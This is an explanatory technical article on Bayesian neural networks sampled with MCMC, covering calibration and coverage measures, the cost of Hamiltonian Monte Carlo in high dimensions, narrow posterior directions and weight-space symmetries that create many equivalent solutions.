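# Why Bayesian neural networks sampled with MCMC struggle to give calibrated uncertainty

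## What is a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty band, and when is it calibrated?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and ordinary training finds one setting of those weights that fits the data. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, with more probable settings counting for more. The more the probable settings disagree about an input, the wider the uncertainty band around the prediction. This is useful in areas such as medicine and autonomous driving, where a wrong prediction does less harm if its band is wide.

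Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the possible weights one step at a time, is the usual way to sample the distribution without assuming its shape. The resulting error bars can be wrong because the algorithm sampled badly, but they can also be wrong when it sampled perfectly.

The field dates from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and argued in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992) that a classifier should average over the distribution of its weights. MacKay approximated that distribution with a Gaussian around one good solution. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, sampled from the distribution instead, using an algorithm now better known as Hamiltonian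 Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to make long moves. Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), reported good results from large networks on small data sets.

### From weights to a forecast

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights together, $f_\theta(x)$ the function they produce, and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data, a set of input–output pairs. The model builder has to choose two things, the first of which is the prior, $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. A common default gives every weight an independent Gaussian centred on zero. Individual weights are hard to interpret, so the way to understand a prior is to draw random weights from it and plot the resulting functions. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this for two widths of a Gaussian prior, and the wider one produced visibly wigglier functions.

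The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the observed outputs if $\theta$ were the true setting. For regression, where the output is a number, the standard choice is

$$y = f_\theta(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

A function that passes close to the data gets a high likelihood, and the noise level $\sigma$ determines how close is close enough. Bayes' rule combines the two choices into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after taking the training data into account:

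$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The denominator is an integral with one dimension per network weight, and nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. But it does not depend on $\theta$, so the numerator alone determines how much more probable one weight setting is than another, which is all that sampling requires.

To forecast the output $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, the network averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

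$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta^{(s)}).$$

The integral is as intractable as the denominator, so the sum on the right estimates it by Monte Carlo from $S$ sampled weight settings $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(S)}$. In regression, this estimate is the average of $S$ bell curves, one centered on each sampled function's value. With independent draws, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$ (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004, *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*), so four times as many draws halve the error, whatever the number of weights. A few hundred networks may well be enough for the averaging, but it is hard to get draws from the posterior at all.

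### What a Markov chain delivers

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. In MCMC the states are weight settings. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, works like this:

1. From the current setting $\theta$, propose a nearby setting $\theta'$ at random.
2. Compute the ratio $r$ of the two posterior densities. The unknown denominator cancels.
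3. Move to $\theta'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$. Otherwise stay, and record $\theta$ a second time.

The chain always accepts a proposal with twice the density, and accepts one with half the density half the time. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (Chandra and Simmons, 2023), a tutorial with code, explains that this rule satisfies detailed balance, which means that under the posterior, a move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is exactly as frequent as the reverse move. So if the chain's position already follows the posterior, it will still follow it at every later step. HMC makes much better proposals but uses the same kind of acceptance test.

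So far we have assumed that the chain has already reached the posterior, but a real run begins somewhere else, often at random weights. Roberts and Rosenthal state a theorem for this case. If the chain can reach every region with positive posterior probability and does not cycle with a fixed period, its distribution converges to the posterior from almost any start as the number of steps goes to infinity. Averages along the run also converge to the corresponding posterior averages. They point out that the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

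One of their toy examples shows how much the rate of convergence matters. A chain has three states, and the distribution that gives each a probability of one third is stationary, meaning that the chain preserves it. From state 1 or 2 the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and it never leaves state 3. A run that starts at 1 never reaches state 3, yet its record of 1s and 2s looks as if the chain has converged. This chain breaks the theorem's conditions. If we add a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, of moving from 2 to 3 or back, the theorem applies, and in the long run the chain spends a third of its time in state 3. But a run of 10,000 steps from state 1 will still miss state 3 more than 99 times in 100, and its record will then look just like the first chain's.

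Runs for neural networks are finite and often need a lot of computation. Neal's 2022 experiments included a network of 17,457 parameters, tiny by current standards, for which 4,000 iterations took ten hours on one graphics processor. Practitioners discard the early part of a run as burn-in and treat the rest as draws from the posterior. Successive draws resemble one another, so $S$ of them carry less information than $S$ independent draws would. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives exactness in the limit as the main advantage of sampling, but warns that exploring the posterior satisfactorily can take a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions. More recently, *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as long as the ordinary training that found it, whereas older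 methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long.

### Two bands around one forecast

A Bayesian neural network's 95% function band at an input $x$ is the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $f_\theta(x)$ across the sampled weight settings $\theta$. It describes where the function might be and leaves out observation noise. Adding a random draw of noise to each $f_\theta(x)$ and taking the same percentiles gives the 95% predictive band, which is expected to contain 95% of new observations at $x$.

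A single identity connects the two. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, a 2017 paper, used the law of total variance to split the spread of a Bayesian network's forecast. For the regression model above it reads

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(\sigma_\theta^2(x)\big)}_{\text{noise variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{function variance}}.$$

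Here $\sigma_\theta^2(x)$ is the noise variance at $x$ under the weights $\theta$. Some networks learn this variance as a second output. Researchers call the noise term aleatoric uncertainty and the function term epistemic uncertainty. More training data normally shrinks the function term but not the noise term. If the noise level is a constant $\sigma$, the noise term is $\sigma^2$ everywhere, so any variation in the total across inputs comes from the function term, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) notes for its own experiments.

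The predictive variance is the sum of the function variance and the noise variance, so a function band a quarter as wide as the noise band widens the predictive band by only about 3 per cent. On noisy data, you can therefore tell very little from the predictive band about whether the function band is good.

### Calibration, coverage and two scores

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For bands the relevant frequency is coverage. Given $N$ held-out observations and a band $B(x)$ at each input, the empirical coverage is

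$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\,y_n \in B(x_n)\,\},$$

the fraction of observations that land inside. For a 95% predictive band it should come out near 0.95. The coverage of a function band has the same formula with the true value $f(x_n)$ in place of $y_n$. The trouble is that nobody observes $f(x_n)$. Outside simulations, and the rare problems with a known answer, researchers can measure predictive coverage and have to infer function coverage. The fraction is also an average over inputs, so a band that is too wide in one region and too narrow in another can still score 0.95.

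Classifiers output probabilities, and calibration takes a slightly different form. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a predicted probability $h(x)$ of class 1, Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, gives the standard definition: $h$ is calibrated if, for every value $\hat p$,

$$P(Y=1\mid h(X)=\hat p) = \hat p.$$

Among all the cases to which the model gives 70 per cent, 70 per cent should belong to class 1. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ test cases into $M$ bins by predicted probability and compares, within each bin, the actual frequency of class 1 with the average prediction:

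$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{freq}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$. Suppose 100 cases have an average prediction of 0.9 and 80 of them turn out to be class 1, while another 100 have an average prediction of 0.3 and 30 turn out to be class 1. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. For a sense of what good values look like, Sommer and Rügamer cite an image classifier with 73 million weights on which a sampler reached a calibration error of 0.005, against 0.014 for a strong non-sampling baseline. (The measure there was a close relative of ECE.) Sampled networks can be very well calibrated on the kind of data they trained on.

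A low ECE does not make a forecast useful. If half of all cases belong to class 1, a model that answers 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero and has learned nothing about individual cases. Log predictive density is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average logarithm of the probability, or for continuous outputs the probability density, that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

$$\mathrm{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\mathcal{D}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta^{(s)})\right).$$

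Higher scores are better. The score penalises forecasts that are confidently wrong or needlessly vague, and its expected value is greatest when the forecast equals the true distribution. The best attainable value depends on the noise in the data, which is usually unknown, so the score can rank methods on the same test set, but a single value is hard to interpret.

### A worked example

For example, the sampled functions at one input might have mean $m$ and standard deviation 0.03, while the true function is $m + 0.1$ there. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, which the model specifies correctly.

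The 95% function band is $m \pm 1.96\times 0.03$, or about $m \pm 0.06$. The true value is 0.1 from $m$, which is more than three standard deviations, so it lies well outside the band.

The predictive band has a total variance of $0.2^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.0409$, so its standard deviation is 0.202 and the band is $m \pm 0.40$. A new observation equals $m + 0.1 + 0.2Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. It falls in the band when $Z$ is between $-2.48$ and $1.48$, which happens 92.4 per cent of the time. Many practitioners would accept that coverage for a 95 per cent band, even though the band's centre is 0.1 below the true function.

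The error barely matters for predicting a single noisy measurement, but it does matter for predicting the average of 100 measurements of the same thing. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.02, and the 95% band for the average is about $\pm 0.07$, which contains the average only about 7 per cent of the time. The error also matters to anyone who wants the function itself, for instance as an estimate of a physical relationship.

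The example makes the test look better than it often is, because it assumes that the model knows the noise level, which many networks learn from the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a learned noise variance absorbs the squared error of the mean prediction along with the real noise. If the mean is off by 0.1 across the data, the learned variance tends towards $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$. The predictive band then widens to $\pm 0.44$ and covers 95.3 per cent of observations, which is almost perfect coverage. The function band stays the same and still misses the true function.

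### Three ways for a band to fail

A gap like the one in the example can come from a sampling error or a wrong model, and an insensitive test can miss either. The two causes have different remedies, so it helps to know how each would look.

*Sampling error* means that the draws do not represent the posterior. In the example, a chain that never left one region could explain the gap of 0.1. Too few draws could not, because the average of 100 independent draws with a spread of 0.03 is typically off by only 0.003. Suppose the exact posterior puts half its weight on functions near $m$ and half on functions near $m+0.1$. Its 95% function band then runs from about $m-0.05$ to $m+0.15$ and contains the truth. A chain stuck in the lower region gives a band of $m \pm 0.06$, which misses the truth. In this case the model was fine, and a longer run or several chains from different starting points might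 fix the band.

A *wrong model* means that the posterior itself is in the wrong place, because the prior or the likelihood does not suit the problem. The sampled functions might then all give values near $m$, and a longer chain would only estimate the same misplaced band more precisely. Splitting the variance does not reveal this error, because function variance measures how far the sampled functions spread around their own mean, not how far that mean is from the truth. Jiménez and colleagues mainly criticise current methods for this omission. Their example uses artificial data with a region where the function is hard to learn and there is almost no noise. Regularisation, the pressure towards simple functions in training, kept a group of separately trained networks from recovering the function there. The networks' estimated noise rose while their estimated function uncertainty stayed low,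 the reverse of what a user would need. Because these networks were an ensemble and not an MCMC sample, the example does not show what an exact posterior would have done on the same data, but function variance leaves out the distance from the truth in both cases.

An *insensitive test* fails to detect an error in the band rather than creating one. With 100 held-out observations, the measured coverage of a perfect 95% band varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, so a true coverage of 92.4% will often pass. The shortfall reaches two standard errors only with roughly 300 observations. With a learned noise level there is no shortfall to find, so a larger test set does not help. Log predictive density is a better test in principle. In the version with known noise, the 0.1 error lowers it by 0.12 per observation. But a tester who did not know the noise level could not recognise the loss,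 because a perfect forecast of slightly noisier data, with a standard deviation of 0.226 instead of 0.2, would get the same score.

Calibration has the same limitation for classifiers. Hoarau's paper starts from the observation that classical calibration assesses the predicted probabilities but not the epistemic uncertainty. Two networks might both give a case a 70 per cent probability of class 1. In one, every sampled weight setting outputs 0.7, while in the other, half of the settings output 0.5 and half output 0.9. The second network has a far wider function band, but ECE is identical for both because it uses only the average prediction.

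## Why does sampling get so expensive as the number of weights grows?

An MCMC chain avoids sampling error only if it visits the regions that hold most of the posterior probability. With many weights, those regions are thin and lie far from the peak of the density, so the chain has to move through them in small steps. Each accurate step also requires a pass through the whole training set.

### Where the probability is

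A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, where every weight independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, illustrates the effect of dimension without a network. Its density is highest at the centre, but the probability of a region is its density times its volume, and there is hardly any volume near the centre when $d$ is large. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) divides each axis into three equal parts, with the peak in the middle one. The central box takes up 1/3 of the volume in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. In a million dimensions, the fraction is $3^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

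If we draw from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance $r^2$ from the centre is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so $r^2$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In a million dimensions, $r^2$ is 1,000,000, give or take 1,414. Near $r = 1{,}000$, a change of 1 in $r$ changes $r^2$ by about 2,000, so $r$ is 1,000, give or take 0.7. Practically no draw falls anywhere near the peak, even though the density there is about $e^{500{,}000}$ times the density at $r = 1{,}000$.

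This shell is an example of a typical set, the region that contains nearly all of the probability. The shell gets thinner relative to its radius as dimensions are added, an effect called concentration of measure. Two independent draws lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so they are about 1,414 apart. A sampler has to travel distances like that while staying within a shell about 1 thick.

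In a network's posterior, too, the greater volume away from a peak outweighs the higher density near it, although the posterior is not Gaussian and its typical set has a much more complicated shape. The prior can account for much of the posterior's size. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled image and text classifiers with HMC and found that most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior, so the data had hardly narrowed the distributions of those weights individually.

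### Why random steps fail

The Metropolis algorithm usually proposes a move by adding an independent Gaussian nudge, with standard deviation $s$, to every weight. On the million-dimensional Gaussian, starting from a typical point, the log density then falls by approximately

$$1000\,s\,Z + 500{,}000\,s^2,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The first term depends on whether the nudge happens to point inwards or outwards. The second is always a loss. Almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the line from the centre, and a straight move at right angles to that line leads out of the shell, to where the density is lower.

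With a step size of $s = 0.1$, a tenth of each weight's standard deviation, the log density falls by 5,000, give or take 100, and the chain almost never accepts a proposal. With $s = 0.0024$, the most efficient setting, it accepts about 23 per cent of proposals. But each accepted move then covers a distance of only about 2.4 in a random direction, and because random moves partly cancel, the total distance grows with the square root of their number. Even for this target, the easiest there is, the theory in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) implies that a weight needs about 1.5 million proposals before its correlation with its starting value drops to 0.37.

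### One iteration of HMC

The gradient of the log density could supply a better direction, but following it alone leads to the peak, where there is little probability mass. Betancourt compares the peak to a planet and the gradient to its gravity. A satellite at rest falls to the surface, while one with the right sideways momentum stays in orbit. HMC gives the weights momentum to keep them from falling to the peak in the same way.

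Let $U(\theta) = -\log\,[\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,]$ be the potential energy of a weight setting, so that probable settings have low energy. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a momentum $p$, one number per weight, from a standard Gaussian. The total energy is $H = U(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert p\rVert^2$, where the second term is the kinetic energy.
2. Simulate the motion with $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:
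$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta).$$
3. Compute the energy error, $\Delta H = H_{\text{end}} - H_{\text{start}}$, and accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$. Otherwise record the old weights a second time.
4. Throw the momentum away and start again.

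Exact motion would keep $H$ constant, so the chain would accept every proposal, however far away it was. Leapfrog steps only approximate the motion, so the chain rejects some proposals. Because leapfrog is exactly reversible and preserves volume, the test in the third step removes all the bias from this approximation. The energy error usually stays bounded instead of building up over the steps. Neal's *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) has a two-dimensional example in which 25 steps end with an error of 0.41, giving an acceptance probability of 0.66.

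Drawing fresh momentum lets the chain move between the inside and the outside of the shell. In the million-dimensional Gaussian, $U$ and the kinetic energy each vary by about 707 across draws. Each trajectory converts part of its new kinetic energy into potential energy, so a few iterations can cover the whole range. An accepted random-walk step changes $U$ by only about 1, up or down, so covering the same range takes on the order of $d$ such steps.

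The user still has to choose the trajectory length, $\varepsilon L$. If it is too short, HMC behaves like a random walk, and if it is too long, the path doubles back and wastes steps. The best length also varies across the distribution. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Hoffman and Gelman published in 2014, extends each trajectory until going further would bring its ends closer together, then draws the next state from the points along it. Implementations usually add dual averaging, which adjusts the step size until the acceptance rate reaches a target (*Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples*, 2025). Betancourt suggests a target between 0.6 and 0.8. NUTS saves the user a lot of trial and error, but it still needs a gradient for every step.

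### How the cost grows with dimension

HMC needs more steps as the number of weights $d$ grows because its energy error adds up across weights. Over a trajectory of fixed length, leapfrog with step size $\varepsilon$ makes an energy error for each weight proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Positive and negative errors nearly cancel, leaving an average proportional to $\varepsilon^4$ per weight, or $d\varepsilon^4$ in total. This total must stay around 1 or below for the chain to accept often, so $\varepsilon$ must shrink as $d^{-1/4}$ and the number of steps grows as $d^{1/4}$. For a random walk with step size $s$, the average drop in log posterior density per proposal is proportional to $ds^2$, so $s$ must shrink as $d^{-1/2}$. Because the moves do not keep to one direction, the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance grows as $1/s^2$, which is proportional to $d$.

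The Langevin sampler, also called MALA, scales better than random-walk Metropolis but worse than HMC. Each proposal takes one step along the gradient and adds noise, which is the same as HMC with a single leapfrog step. Beskos and colleagues proved the scaling result for HMC and collected the results for the other two samplers. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of HMC, gives the same exponents. Every step takes at least $d$ operations for $d$ weights, so the total work grows with one more power of $d$ than the number of steps.

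| Sampler | Step size shrinks as | Steps per nearly independent draw | The same for $d = 10^6$, ignoring constants | Total work | Best acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | $d^{-1/2}$ | $d$ | 1,000,000 | $d^2$ | 0.234 |
| Langevin | $d^{-1/6}$ | $d^{1/3}$ | 100 | $d^{4/3}$ | 0.574 |
| HMC | $d^{-1/4}$ | $d^{1/4}$ | 32 | $d^{5/4}$ | 0.651 |

These results assume that the target is a product of independent, identical and smooth components, and that the chain has already reached it. They leave out the time a chain needs to get there from random weights. Neal concedes that no real problem looks like this, though some may behave similarly. *Optimal Scaling of Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithms on General Target Distributions* (2019) says that the product structure "severely limits" where the results apply. The weights of a neural network are neither independent nor identical,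 so I would not use the table to predict how much computation a particular run needs.

A Gaussian with equal widths is a useful baseline because its leapfrog error has an exact formula, which implies that HMC needs about 26 steps per nearly independent draw in a million dimensions. Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 steps per draw for an image classifier. Dimension alone rules out the random walk, but it explains very little of the computation HMC needs on a real network. In theory, the effect of dimension can be made even smaller. Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, construct Langevin-like samplers whose proposal variance shrinks with the dimension $d$ only as $d^{-\mu}$, with $\mu$ as close to zero as one likes.

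### Narrow directions

The rest of the step count comes mostly from differences in the posterior's width across directions. If the posterior has standard deviation $\sigma$ in some direction, $U$ has curvature $1/\sigma^2$ in that direction, and Neal shows that leapfrog is stable only while $\varepsilon < 2\sigma$. Above that limit the energy error grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the chain rejects almost every proposal. The standard algorithm uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every direction, so the narrowest direction limits the step size, while the widest determines how far the trajectory has to go. The number of steps is therefore roughly the largest standard deviation divided by the smallest.

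Neal's 100-dimensional example has independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00. HMC needed a step size of about 0.013 and 150 steps per trajectory. To give a random walk the same computing time, Neal counted 150 of its updates as one iteration. After 1,000 iterations, HMC's errors in the estimated means were about ten times smaller, except for the few narrowest variables. The random walk does worse because the number of updates it needs grows roughly with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations.

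Differences in width between components can also make the dimension penalty worse. For single-step samplers, such as the Langevin sampler, Dobson and colleagues found that if the $i$-th component has a width proportional to $1/i$, the step size has to shrink by a further factor of $d$.

The usual remedy is preconditioning, which rescales the weights so that the posterior has a similar width in every direction. In HMC this means drawing the momentum from a Gaussian whose covariance, the mass matrix, is the inverse of the posterior covariance. Dobson and colleagues prove that the right rescaling removes the slowdown from unequal widths when the components are independent. *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (2026) is an attempt to learn a good rescaling from the chain's draws and gradients.

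A mass matrix helps only so much with a network. A full covariance matrix for a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to be practical. A diagonal matrix is small enough to use, but it leaves out correlations, so a narrow direction that combines many weights stays narrow. The width of the posterior in a given direction also changes from place to place. In a network with hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output), the weights going out of a unit determine how sensitive the likelihood is to the weights coming in. Where the outgoing weights are large, the posterior allows only small changes to the incoming ones. Neal used this to set a separate step size for each weight, but no single mass matrix would suit both the regions where the outgoing weights are large and those where they are small.

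A step size that is too large for one region can also cause sampling error that is hard to notice. Suppose a region holds a substantial share of the probability but is too narrow for the current $\varepsilon$. A chain that entered it would reject nearly every proposal and stay for a very long time. Since the algorithm preserves the posterior, the chain must enter very rarely, and a run of ordinary length may never do so. Neal warns that the result can be drastically wrong while preliminary runs look fine. Betancourt describes a partial safeguard, which is that a trajectory's energy usually grows rapidly towards infinity when it meets curvature the step size cannot handle, and software can flag this as a divergence. This only works if some trajectory gets close enough to the region to diverge.

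A sampler can change its step size as it moves. The method in *Locally adaptive step sizes for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods* (2026) splits a step into 2, 4, 8 or more smaller ones until the error is acceptable. Trying each split uses gradients, so under one of its criteria, a step that ends up split into four takes ten gradient evaluations going forward. The method then needs a backward pass to stay reversible. The extra computation can be worthwhile when narrow regions are rare, but it is less attractive if small steps are needed almost everywhere.

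*Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) compared plain HMC with a hybrid method that first fits an approximation to the posterior that takes less computation. Plain HMC encountered infinite gradients. On a fluid dynamics problem, it needed a step size one-fifth of the hybrid's to reach the same 80 per cent acceptance rate.

### A full pass through the data for every step

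The potential energy of a network is a sum over the training examples:

$$U(\theta) = -\log p(\theta) - \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta).$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is also a sum over all $N$ examples. The last momentum half-update of one leapfrog step and the first of the next use the same weights, so they can share a gradient, and each step needs about one full gradient evaluation.

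Ordinary training avoids summing over the whole dataset by estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples. HMC cannot do the same and remain exact. Its energy error stays small because every step of a trajectory uses the same energy function, and drawing a new random batch at each step would change that function slightly. The acceptance test would still need the full sum. Some samplers use small batches anyway and give up exactness for speed.

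Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 training images. Their ordinary training baseline used batches of 80, so it updated the weights 512 times in a single pass through the data, while HMC took one leapfrog step.

### The cost for one image classifier

For the trajectory length, Izmailov and colleagues used the rule

$$\tau = \frac{\pi\,\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation. The rule comes from the Gaussian with equal widths, in which every weight swings back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, the new position depends only on the momentum, which was random, so the draw is independent of the one before. A real posterior does not behave this neatly, but the rule is reasonable if most weights keep roughly their prior width, as they did in this study. The researchers also tested different lengths, and longer trajectories gave better accuracy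 and log-likelihood.

Their prior variance for the image data was 1/5, so $\alpha = 0.447$ and $\tau = 0.702$. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, each requiring a full pass through the data. Their ordinary training run took 500 passes, so a single HMC sample used about as many passes as training 140 networks.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, each with 50 burn-in iterations and 240 that they kept. Getting those 720 samples took $870 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61$ million passes through the data, as many as about 122,000 ordinary training runs. On 512 TPUs, Google's specialised processors for machine learning, each iteration took roughly an hour, so a chain of 290 iterations took about twelve days. They used HMC to get the most accurate reference they could, and say they do not propose it as a practical method.

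The prior directly affects the number of steps per sample because it sets the trajectory length. Their text classifier had a prior variance of 1/40 and needed only 24,836 steps per sample with the same step size. For one later set of experiments, they chose an even narrower prior to save steps. This is a little awkward, since a prior is supposed to express beliefs about the function rather than limits on computation.

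The other way to reduce computation would be to use a larger step size. Izmailov and colleagues tried four step sizes on the image classifier, running 50 iterations with each. They left out the accept/reject step but recorded the acceptance probabilities it would have used. The step counts below are calculated from the trajectory length.

| Step size | Leapfrog steps per iteration | Average acceptance probability | Test log-likelihood |
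|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | about 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | about 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | about 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

The acceptance rate at the smallest step size is close to the theoretical optimum of 65 per cent. It falls as the steps get larger, but far more slowly than the theory for product targets suggests. By that theory, a step five times as large should multiply the typical energy error by 25 and cut acceptance from 72 per cent to practically zero, but acceptance fell only to 46 per cent. One likely reason is that a run which never rejects a proposal can move into regions where its step size works well, so the four runs may have measured acceptance in different places.

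For the same reason, the table does not show that larger steps are more efficient. Dividing steps by acceptance gives about 97,000 gradients per accepted proposal at the smallest step size and about 30,000 at the next, but a real chain with rejections might get stuck where these runs moved on. The log-likelihoods are easier to interpret. Steps five or ten times larger, which need 80 to 90 per cent less computation, lowered the log-likelihood by only about 0.01, while steps 50 times larger lowered it by more than 0.5. So a good deal of the 61 million passes may have gone into following the posterior more exactly, with little effect on the predictions for ordinary test images.

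## What do the many equivalent and separate solutions do to a chain?

Narrow directions would slow a chain down even if the posterior were a single region. A neural network's posterior also contains an astronomical number of regions that are copies of one another, because different weights can produce exactly the same function. It may contain a few regions that produce different functions too. A chain can miss copies without affecting its predictions, but if it misses a different function, its uncertainty band will be too narrow or in the wrong place.

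### Why different weights give the same function

A network with one hidden layer of $M$ units computes

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, h(u_m^\top x + b_m).$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias $b_m$, applies an activation function $h$ and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight $v_m$. The network adds up these results, so swapping two units, together with their weights and biases, only changes the order of the sum. There are $M!$ possible orders, so the same function appears $M!$ times in weight space.

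Some activation functions add further copies of each solution. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the function. Each unit's signs can be flipped independently, which adds a factor of $2^M$ for a layer of $M$ units. A layer of 50 tanh units therefore has $50! \times 2^{50} \approx 3.4\times 10^{79}$ equivalent copies of each solution. The factors multiply across layers, and *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer et al., 2023) gives a total of $2.6\times 10^{54}$ for three layers of 16 tanh units.

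The ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, has a continuous version of the same property. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a curve rather than a set of separate points.

Copies always have the same likelihood, so they have the same posterior density if the prior gives them equal density. A Gaussian prior with one common variance does this for copies made by reordering or sign flips, but not for copies made by rescaling, because $c$ changes the size of the weights.

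### Ridges of equally good weights

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes $w_2\,h(w_1x)$. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) plots its posterior for a single input, $x=1$, under several activations and priors. If $h$ is the identity and the observed output is 1, every pair with $w_1w_2=1$ fits that observation perfectly. These pairs form two curved ridges, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

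The likelihood is constant along each ridge, so the prior determines where along it the probability lies. The prior density depends on $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is smallest at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the density at $(4, 0.25)$ is less than a thousandth of the density at $(1,1)$. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it is 93 per cent of the density at $(1,1)$, so the posterior extends much further along the ridge. The ridge also gets thinner further out, with a thickness of about $\sigma/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$ for observation noise $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is 0.07 at $(1,1)$ and 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, so a step size that suits the middle of the ridge is too large for its ends.

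To get from one ridge to the other, a chain has to pass through a region where one of the weights is zero and the network predicts 0. The easiest crossing is at the origin. For a prior standard deviation $\tau$, the log density there is lower than at the peaks by

$$\frac{(1-\sigma^2/\tau^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$ the barrier is 49, and a chain will practically never cross it. A narrower prior lowers the barrier, and at $\tau=0.1$ it disappears, but then the only peak is at the origin and the network no longer fits the data. Sommer and colleagues saw a similar loss of fit in larger networks. With 64 tanh units on an aerofoil noise data set, the test error was 0.66 under their narrowest Gaussian prior and 0.23 under one ten times as wide.

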